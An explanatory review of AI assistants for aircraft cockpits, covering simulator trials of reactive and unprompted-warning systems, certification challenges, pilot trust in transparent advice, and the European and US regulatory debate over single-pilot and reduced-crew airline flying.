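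Twenty-four students at the Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, with and without the assistant, so that researchers could measure its effect on workload, decisions and the diagnosis of failures that are hard to interpret. The researchers were still analysing the results in January 2026, and no paper reporting them seems to have appeared since. Captain Jorge Cervantes, one of the students, said the flights had taught him which information pilots trusted and what follow-up questions they asked under pressure. His observations are useful for design, but they don't show that pilots diagnosed the faults faster or more accurately with the assistant.

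*LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, describes a related assistant in more detail. The system connects a language model to a simulated Airbus A320. It waits until the pilot asks something or the aircraft issues a master warning or master caution, the general alerts that direct a crew to the warning screen. It then collects the warning messages and flight data, retrieves the ten most relevant passages from the manuals, adds the runways and weather at nearby airports, and produces a short recommendation. The pilot can ask follow-up questions.

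The assistant is reactive, however sophisticated its answers are. It models the aircraft and its surroundings but not the pilot, who keeps all the authority. In one test scenario, the pilot had to notice a fuel imbalance between the tanks and switch the assistant on before it could identify a possible leak and rank airports for a diversion. In the other, the assistant started automatically when two hydraulic pumps failed during the approach, and it advised the pilot to continue and land.

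Three professional pilots tried these scenarios. All of them liked the help with choosing an airport and wanted to talk to the assistant instead of typing. The researchers also noticed that pilots who followed its instructions resolved the situation faster, but this evidence is anecdotal because the sample was so small.

On flight 447, an assistant of this kind would have received much the same warning messages as the crew, none of which identified the airspeed readings as the problem. It might have recognised the pattern and found the right procedure, or it might have retrieved a separate passage for each consequence of the fault, giving two overloaded pilots more to read. A test with those exact messages would be more informative than one with a clearly labelled fault.

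Other cockpit assistants combine reactive and anticipatory help. Avionics News (2023) describes a digital copilot from the research organisation MITRE that answers requests, such as for the pattern altitude at the destination, and also gives some information without being asked. When it detects a pilot reading back a taxi clearance, it can start giving turn-by-turn directions. Skylar, a commercial assistant, automatically monitors the weather and warns of newly forecast hazards, according to AIN (2025). It also transcribes controllers' calls and suggests a reply, which the pilot can command it to use. The name "copilot" therefore gives little indication of how much a product anticipates pilots' needs.

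### A warning that pilots didn't have to request

An assistant that waits for questions can't help a pilot who doesn't know that anything is wrong. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues tested this with 23 pilots in a simulator. One group had a chatbot that was built on Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model, and had a library of aviation documents. The other had LISA, a program that compares the state of the flight with past accidents and gives short warnings unprompted. Both groups believed they were testing an AI assistant.

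The pilots had to take off from Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, in a fully loaded single-engine aircraft at 39°C. Hot, thin air reduces engine power and lift. In the first scenario, the engine also had a slight fault and reached only 2,500 revolutions per minute, when it should have reached at least 2,650. Pilots could pass only by abandoning the take-off. In the second scenario, the engine worked, but a light wind made it tempting to use the runway that led into a box canyon. They had two attempts to climb to 14,500 feet.

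| Pilots who passed | Chatbot | LISA |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty engine | 0% | 80% |
| Healthy engine | 36% | 100% |

The measured differences in outcomes are very large. The researchers attribute two of the crashes directly to false information from the chatbot. A newer language model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but it would still respond only when asked, and a pilot who hasn't noticed the low engine speed has no reason to ask about it.

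The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of speaking first, however. LISA received live data from the aircraft, while the chatbot started with a description of the aircraft and the two airports. The researchers also based both scenarios on real accidents, and LISA works by looking for resemblances to real accidents. A fairer comparison would give both assistants the same data and advice, and vary only whether the pilot has to ask.

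The pilots also flew no scenario in which LISA should have stayed silent. A program that recommended abandoning every take-off would have scored 100% with the faulty engine, but pilots would soon have switched it off because of its false alarms. The designers of Auto-GCAS spent years working on this problem.

LISA gives warnings without being asked, but it does not anticipate the pilot, because the flight data that trigger its warnings describe only the aircraft. A fixed threshold for engine speed might have detected the first fault without AI. This experiment suggests that designers could gain a great deal from well-chosen unrequested warnings before trying to model the pilot.

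### Small trials of assistants that speak first

Causse and colleagues review several assistants that researchers have tested in simulators with a few pilots. HARVIS compares an approach with limits based on expert pilots' knowledge and suggests a go-around when the aircraft deviates too far from them. FETA calls out an instrument when the pilot has gone too long without looking at it. AdaptiveCoPilot estimates the pilot's workload from blood flow in the brain and changes how it presents guidance. FOCUS highlights neglected information and pulses the cockpit lighting to slow a stressed pilot's breathing to one breath every ten seconds.

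| Assistant | Pilots | Measured effect | Pilots' opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARVIS | 7 | More accurate and timely go-around decisions | High trust |
| FETA | 5 | More attention to the instruments, mixed effect on flying | Slightly higher workload in easy landings |
| AdaptiveCoPilot | 8 | Faster pre-flight tasks | – |
| FOCUS | 5 | – | A valuable, transparent addition |

The most useful combination of results came from HARVIS, whose pilots made better decisions even though their overall workload did not fall significantly. This suggests that an assistant can improve safety without making the job feel easier, and a trial that only asked pilots about their workload could have missed the benefit. FOCUS addresses the startle that the BEA blamed for the first stick movements on flight 447, but five favourable opinions are not enough to show that it would have steadied those movements.

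### Stating an intention instead of leaving the machine to guess

HAIKU, a European project that ran from 2022 to 2025, worked on airliner diversions. dos Reis, Villani and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance*, describe an assistant that helps pilots reroute around bad weather or choose another airport when the destination is unavailable. The pilot and the assistant communicate through "operational intentions", broad goals that both can use.

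If the captain gives priority to reaching a hospital quickly, the assistant ranks the airports on that basis and shows how well each one serves the goal. If the doctors then report that the passenger is stable, the captain can change the priority to keeping more fuel in reserve, and the assistant ranks the airports again. The captain doesn't have to reject the whole plan and search again by hand.

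This design is more anticipatory than the Stanford assistant because it fits its advice to what the pilot wants. But it asks the pilot for much of that information, whereas the Pilot's Associate was designed to deduce it from switches and levers. Asking takes a little of the pilot's time but avoids some wrong guesses. The design can still fail if the captain changes the plan without updating the intention, for example when an emergency leaves no time to do so.

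The HAIKU paper was written midway through the project and reports no results. The team was trying out different divisions of responsibility in simulations with pilots and using STPA, a method for finding dangerous interactions that can occur even when every part works as designed. For example, an assistant could correctly rank airports for a goal the pilot has abandoned.

### Taking over when the pilot looks elsewhere

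MIT's Air-Guardian is designed to detect a lapse in a pilot's attention before it causes a problem. An eye tracker records where the pilot is looking. The machine's "attention" is a map of the parts of the camera image that most affect its neural network's output. AVweb's *MIT's AI Copilot Improves Human Pilot Performance* reports that the machine takes control if the pilot's gaze doesn't match this map.

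Of the designs compared here, Air-Guardian has the most authority and monitors the pilot most closely. It predicts from the pilot's gaze when they are about to miss something, and acts on that prediction. This puts it towards the anticipatory end of the range, although it infers attention, not intent. The design includes a plan for passing control to the machine, but pilots may not understand why a handover happened, because people aren't fully aware of where they have been looking.

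The assumption that gaze shows whether a pilot is paying proper attention is also questionable. A pilot who looks away from the spot the machine has selected may be distracted or may have seen another aircraft that the machine failed to detect, and the mismatch is the same in both cases. People can also look straight at an instrument without taking in the reading. AVweb reported that early tests showed lower flight risk and more successful navigation, but it gave no figures.

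FETA had a milder version of this problem, because its voice alerts could come when nothing was wrong and could interfere with radio calls. Causse and colleagues describe a remedy from Schwerd and Schulte, whose assistant also checks the flight data before it alerts a pilot. A pilot who hasn't looked at the speed for a while gets an alert only if the lapse matters. The check greatly reduced unnecessary alerts, and the assistant still detected genuine lapses. HARVIS similarly prompts the pilot to look at an instrument only if its reading is abnormal. Air-Guardian would probably need such a check even more, since a false alarm takes control of the aircraft away from the pilot.

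### How much explanation pilots need

The JARVIS study examined how much pilots need to know about the AI before they trust it. Its announcements contain no answer, but other cockpit studies suggest that a short, relevant explanation works better than a long one. Pilots who tested HARVIS trusted it most when it explained its reasoning. But in a separate study of a version that proposed new routes, pilots reported that it sometimes displayed too much data, which added to their workload.

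DLR compared two versions of another assistant, the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System, that differed in how much of their working they showed. *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (Ternus, 2026) found that more transparency didn't necessarily increase trust, but helped pilots assess whether their level of trust was appropriate. Being able to make that assessment matters more for calibrated trust than a higher trust rating does.

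Pilots need different explanations from engineers. Würfel (2026), in *Operational explainability of AI*, uses the term "operational explainability" for explanations that let end users such as pilots understand how the AI reached a result. In the diversion example, a table of neural network weights would be useless to the captain. The message "Nearest airport rejected: crosswind above limit" gives the captain something to check in two seconds, and the full comparison can wait until the captain has time to read it.

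Preferences alone can't establish how much an assistant should explain. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues cite one experiment in which people rated the simplest explanations highest, and others in which more transparency did not necessarily lead to better outcomes. A stronger test would include some wrong recommendations and count how many pilots catch them with each kind of explanation.

### Certifying software that learns and speaks unprompted

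Engineers normally certify flight software by writing down what it must do and tracing each requirement to the code that does it. A trained model has no particular line of code that makes it recommend one airport over another. In its 2024 guidance, EASA therefore asks developers to define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the training data cover them, and test the model on data it hasn't seen. The guidance applies only to models that stop learning before approval. An assistant that kept adapting to its pilot in service would gradually come to differ from the system the regulator had examined.

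Assistants that speak unprompted are harder to test. When a pilot asks a question, testers can check the answer against the manual. When the assistant decides when to speak, they also have to judge whether a correct message came too early or interrupted something more important, and whether the assistant stayed silent when it should have spoken. Missed messages matter because pilots may come to take silence as a sign that nothing needs their attention. Whether a message helps also depends on what the pilot is doing, so testers need simulator trials with people as well as software runs.

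Trials with people are far too small to prove reliability, though. The 21 JARVIS pilots flew 63 situations with the assistant. Even if it never gave dangerous advice, and each flight were independent evidence, the true rate of dangerous advice could still be as high as 4.6% per flight (at 95% confidence). Regulators expect a "major" failure, the category in which Boeing placed an MCAS fault, to occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 300,000 hours without a failure. Developers therefore have to combine human trials with automated tests, and limit the harm the assistant can do when it is wrong.

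*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) evaluates language models as agents that carry out aircraft emergency procedures in an executable cockpit. Language models need repeated tests because they can answer the same question differently each time. A model that skips a checklist step in one run out of ten might look excellent in a demonstration but would be a poor assistant during an engine fire.

Kirwan's 2025 human factors requirements address the working relationship between human and machine more than the algorithm. The 165 detailed requirements cover eight areas, from human-centred design to the organisation's readiness to use the system. To meet them, a design team has to settle matters such as who is responsible for what, how human and machine communicate, and how they recover from each other's mistakes. Designers can use the list to find gaps in a design like AIR-DA's early on, but they still have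 to find the right threshold for a warning by experiment, as the Auto-GCAS team did.

Certification also affects which functions reach the cockpit first. AIN's *Collins Maps Automation Push for Flight Deck, ATC* (2026) reports that Collins is developing software that automatically brings up the right checklist when something goes wrong in flight, and a function that transcribes controllers' calls. Both are modest compared with the goals for AIR-DA, and the pilot can check either one against another source. But Nate Boelkins, the head of the company's avionics business, could not give a firm date for their entry into service, because it depends on certification.

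## Flying an airliner with one pilot at the controls

The JARVIS assistants are for today's crews of two, but some manufacturers want automation that would let one pilot fly an airliner alone for hours. *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Single Pilot Operations Era* (Pechlivanis, Ziakkas and colleagues, 2026) traces the decline in cockpit crews from five people (captain, co-pilot, flight engineer, navigator and radio operator) to two. It attributes the success of these reductions to gradual introduction and to evidence that the new equipment could do the work. Going from two to one is a different kind of change, because nobody would be left to watch the remaining pilot.

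### Two proposals

In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots take off and land together, but one rests for part of the cruise while the other flies alone. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies the whole flight alone. According to EASA's *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*, European rules require two pilots at the controls of all commercial jets and of any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Pilots may already take turns napping in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover. Rest periods in extended minimum-crew operations would last 120 to 150 minutes.

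Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA for the cruise proposal between 2019 and 2022, Travel Tomorrow reports. Aviacionaldia's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023) quotes Airbus as saying it was not studying flights with only one pilot on board. An industry source said an A350 for these operations would have extra automatic protection against fire and engine failure, and its autopilot would keep working in more situations than it does today. That would reduce the risk of a sudden handover like the one on flight 447.

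EASA would allow cruising with one pilot at the controls only on aircraft certified for it. The crew would also have to be able to return to two-pilot flying at any time, unless a pilot was incapacitated. The resting pilot would therefore be the backup for most of what the automation and the lone pilot can't handle.

### What the second pilot does

A second pilot shares the flying and the radio work and also monitors the other pilot. Pechlivanis and colleagues call this social redundancy. Each pilot corrects the other's understanding of the situation, notices when the other's performance slips, and steadies the other under stress.

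| Second pilot's job | What a machine would need to do it |
|---|---|
| Reading checklists and answering routine radio calls | A command, a fault or a message to react to |
| Checking a simple entry, such as a new altitude | Two values to compare |
| Preparing the next step, such as the arrival | Knowledge of the task, and of the pilot's plan if it is unusual |
| Checking a judgement, such as the choice of diversion airport | A forecast of the situation, and the pilot's priorities |
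| Noticing that a colleague is tired or confused | A model of the person |
| Steadying a colleague after a shock | A model of the person |
| Taking over from a colleague who is ill | A way to detect the illness, then automatic flight and landing |

Reactive assistance can cover checklists, simple comparisons and much of the flying. Preparing an arrival mostly requires knowledge of the task, as with AIR-DA. Jobs that depend on the other pilot's condition or reasoning are much harder to automate, and they matter most when something has already gone wrong.

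Pechlivanis and colleagues want pilots to learn to write structured prompts for an AI copilot. In an earlier study by two of them, such prompts raised the average task-success score from 2.8 to 4.6. But a pilot too tired to notice a mistake won't write a prompt about it, whereas a human colleague might point it out unasked.

### Waking a colleague

EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres to study whether one pilot in cruise would be as safe as two. The researchers used interviews, a large survey, earlier research and two simulator experiments. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) conclude that an equivalent level of safety can't currently be demonstrated. This is weaker than a finding that the proposal is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, so they mostly had to judge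 today's technology.

One hazard is sleep inertia, the grogginess and poor thinking that follow waking. Earlier research suggests it can last up to 35 minutes. If a resting pilot were woken to help with a problem, the pilot flying would have to manage it alone until the inertia passed, possibly with the other pilot in the next seat but not yet fit to touch the controls or help make decisions.

Some emergencies develop much faster. When the captain of flight 447 returned from his rest, 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was already falling in a stall. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what had happened and put on a mask in that time.

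Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"*, tested five crews in an A320 simulator with a slower emergency. In three crews, the captain had to wake the co-pilot after 67 minutes because the destination airport had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews faced the same fire after the co-pilot had completed a full rest period and been awake for about an hour.

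The crews with a newly woken pilot were almost as quick as the others. They pressed the fire button after an average of 1.0 minute, compared with 0.9, and released the second extinguisher after 2.0 minutes, compared with 1.8. But one of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, so the captain had to do both jobs and check his own work.

The result is mildly reassuring about short, well-practised drills. It gives little evidence about harder decisions, and five crews are too few for a statistical test. The researchers could measure the sleep of two woken pilots, and both had been in the lightest stage, so the experiment may have missed the worst grogginess. The experiment also raised concerns about the captains left flying. Four of the five reported high fatigue while alone, although they had arrived at three in the morning and couldn't have coffee.

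The captains also hesitated to wake their colleagues, even when they realised that the airport closure required it. In the study's other simulator experiment, which included a sick passenger, pilots who ended their colleague's rest early had a lower workload than those who waited. An assistant could therefore help by predicting that the lone pilot will soon need support and suggesting that they wake the colleague. Forecasts of weather, fuel and airport closures might be enough for many of these suggestions, without a model of either pilot. A false alarm would interrupt the colleague's sleep, which is much less serious than an unwanted change of route.

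Deciding when the woken pilot is ready is harder. People judge their own sleep inertia poorly, but a fixed recovery time may not work either. Most participants in the second experiment had trouble following one, and some thought it unrealistic for a captain to sit and wait during an emergency. Carmakers have the same problem judging whether a driver is ready to take over.

### Noticing that the pilot is ill

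A second pilot can detect a colleague's incapacitation partly because they sit side by side. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, which Rutten and colleagues use as a benchmark, the other pilot took an average of 90 seconds to notice. The times ranged from 30 seconds to four minutes. If a cabin crew member checked on a single pilot every 15 minutes instead, the average delay would be seven and a half minutes. Some cargo flights have no cabin crew to make these checks.

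A colleague can check on a pilot by asking a question and listening to the answer. Without a colleague, cameras can measure how long the pilot's eyes are closed, but sunglasses and changing light may interfere. The study found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. Another option is a button that the pilot must press at intervals, as some train drivers do. This reactive check would detect a pilot who had collapsed, but a confused pilot might still press the button. Software could also look for illogical inputs, but in cruise a pilot may make no inputs for a long time.

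Subtle incapacitation seems to be far more common than collapse. Pilots in the survey reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*). At that rate, it would happen in about one of every 200 rest periods of two and a half hours. The figure is rough, because the survey didn't define the term and the answers probably include many cases of simple tiredness. Those cases are still relevant, because a lone pilot on a quiet night flight is likely to get tired.

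The same report cites American data from 1980 to 1989. Airlines had 51 cases of pilot incapacitation, and the other pilot landed safely every time. Charter flights and similar operations had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. This comparison exaggerates how much a second pilot would help today. The charter figures come from accident records, which may leave out lone pilots who recovered, and those aircraft had no system like Garmin's Autoland.

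### Losing the cross-check

In the experiment with the sick passenger, one pilot flying alone first chose the wrong diversion airport. After the second pilot returned to the cockpit, the two worked through the decision together and corrected the mistake. An assistant that only calculated fuel and distance might not have helped, since a reachable airport can still be the wrong choice. It would have needed to have information about the pilot's goal, as the HAIKU assistant does.

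In a simulator study led by Randall Bailey and published in 2017, NASA and the FAA had airline pilots handle normal flights and system failures, either in pairs or alone. Pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload and rated safety and performance significantly lower. Pilots still overcame the failures in every crew arrangement.

This result shows that ordinary failures remain manageable without a second pilot, even in a cockpit designed for two. But an airliner has to be safe over millions of flights, and a simulator study can't measure how often a tired pilot flying alone would make a fatal mistake. The participants also knew they were in an experiment, so they had more reason to stay alert than a pilot in the third hour of a quiet night flight.

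### A colleague on the ground

Rutten and colleagues review several ways to replace the second pilot on flights with one pilot throughout. A flight attendant or another employee on board could train as a backup, but would have to stay in practice. Automation could take over the second pilot's work. Someone on the ground could supervise several flights and concentrate on one when its pilot needed help. A ground pilot for every flight would save little, and any ground support needs a secure and reliable data link.

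All of these options still need an aircraft that can fly itself. If the only pilot collapses during take-off, the system must detect it almost instantly and either stop the take-off or continue it, choose an airport and land. As in Bainbridge's irony, the pilot would mostly monitor a nearly autonomous aircraft while staying ready for decisions the machine couldn't make, but would have no colleague to relieve the boredom.

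NASA developed software to help ground operators divert aircraft. It assessed every runway within 200 nautical miles based on weather, terrain and the aircraft's condition, then recommended one. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, twelve airline pilots acted as ground operators. Each pilot worked through six scenarios and had to divert six aircraft per scenario under time pressure.

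The researchers varied how much the software explained. At the lowest level it displayed a recommended runway with basic facts. At the next it added the probability of landing on the first attempt, and at the highest it also gave its reasons. For half the aircraft the best option had an 80–100% chance of success (low risk), and for the other half it had a 40–65% chance (high risk).

| What the software displayed | Looked at other options, low risk | Looked at other options, high risk |
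|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 74% | 73% |
| With probability | 38% | 76% |
| With probability and reasons | 37% | 78% |

The pilots' trust rose with each level of explanation. When the software displayed a probability, they looked up the weather or landing charts behind its recommendation in only 28–44% of cases, compared with 61–65% when it didn't. According to the abstract, they also agreed with the software more often as it explained more, but this effect was not statistically significant. Agreement was already high, at 73–95%.

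Showing the probability caused most of the change in pilots' behaviour. Adding reasons increased trust but had almost no further effect on checking. When the probability was low, pilots seemed to believe the estimate but doubt that the software had found the best airport, so they searched for a better one. This is sensible, and closer to calibrated trust than accepting or rejecting everything the software produces.

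However, the software always recommended the runway it had calculated to be best, so the experiment can't show whether pilots who checked less would have missed bad advice. If the software had used an outdated runway closure, for example, a figure as high as 95% might have discouraged the check that would have found the error. The study also left out the pilot in the air, who might have disagreed with the person on the ground.

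The software predicted the situation but did not model the operator. Many participants wanted it to open the relevant airport charts automatically with each recommendation, which would save work without requiring the software to infer intent.

### Human error and the supply of pilots

The American company Merlin Labs is developing software that can do much of a pilot's work. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* describes a 2026 test flight in a small Cessna Caravan. The software answered a mock air traffic controller by radio in a synthetic voice. When the test pilot said "Authorize", it turned the aircraft to a new course, and it later landed in a slight crosswind. The company has made hundreds of test flights and has an Air Force contract worth more than $100 million to bring the system to C-130 cargo aircraft.

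Merlin's chief executive, Matthew George, told CNN that human error still causes 80% of aviation accidents. Even if that is right, the figure leaves out the flights on which people prevented an accident, including the 51 airline flights in the 1980s that landed safely after a pilot became incapacitated.

An invented example shows how much it matters that crews also prevent accidents. Suppose that ten million flights include ten accidents, eight from human error and two from technical faults, and that crews resolve 10,000 other problems that would have caused accidents. A fully automatic aircraft would avoid the eight human errors but would have to handle those 10,000 problems itself. If it handled 99.9% of them, the remaining ten would cause accidents, which with the two technical faults would bring the total to twelve. It would have to handle more than 99.92% to be safer than the crews.

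The 80% figure is an even weaker argument for flying with one pilot, because that pilot can still make mistakes. If a colleague normally catches nine out of ten, removing the colleague makes uncaught mistakes ten times as common, unless a machine catches them instead. A second pilot doesn't always help; on flight 447, the monitoring pilot noticed the climb but failed to stop it. Human error is still a good reason to add better automation to a two-pilot cockpit, and George himself describes Merlin's aim as "putting AI alongside human pilots".

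The other argument is about pilot supply, since Boeing estimates that airlines will need more than 600,000 new pilots over the next two decades. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* explains that the proposal could let airlines fly some long routes with two pilots instead of three or four. The resting pilot could also sleep properly in a rest area, which may leave both pilots fresher for the landing.

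These savings depend on the limits on pilots' working hours, because two pilots can replace three or four on a very long flight only if regulators count rest taken during cruise and allow longer duty periods. Rutten and colleagues found no sign that regulators planned to do so, so they expected no such savings. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' unions, argues that the proposal is meant to stretch these limits. The unions' suspicion is reasonable, because without longer duty periods airlines would have to pay for new systems and training with little financial return.

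Jason Ambrosi, president of the Air Line Pilots Association in North America, told CNN that the most important safety feature is "two well-trained and rested pilots on the flightdeck". Unions have an interest in protecting jobs, as Merlin does in selling automation. But the European study, which the regulator commissioned, supports the unions' main points about incapacitation and cross-checking, though not the stronger claim that technology can never replace a second pilot. The pilots' associations quoted in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* also say the study is "not a final verdict".

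### The regulators' position at the end of 2026

*EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that EASA had moved its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030 before the study came out. After the study, the agency put separate rules for reduced crews on hold, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. It now wants to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the crew's alertness. EASA says this technology must first be shown to help in normal flights with two pilots.

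The agency does not appear to have changed this position during 2026. None of the 12 new rulemaking tasks in EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) concerns reduced crews, though one would bring the alerting systems on existing large aircraft up to current standards as far as possible. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards separate AI requirements for different areas of aviation, including the cockpit. More AI may therefore reach airliners well before any reduction in crew.

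In the same month, the US FAA stopped granting exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations, smaller jets designed for two pilots, as National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports. With a single pilot, these aircraft had accidents at about twice the rate of related Citations certified under the rules for smaller aircraft. This comparison doesn't measure the benefit of a second pilot, because both groups had only one. The FAA also found missing and falsified training records, so the aircraft's design may not explain the whole difference.

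Testing the smart cockpit with two pilots lets one pilot confirm or reject the system's warnings that the other is drowsy. Engineers can also count the cases of drowsiness that the other pilot noticed but the system missed. But a pilot with a colleague to talk to may stay more alert than one who has been alone for two hours, so good results with two pilots would leave the hardest condition, a long period alone at the controls, untested.
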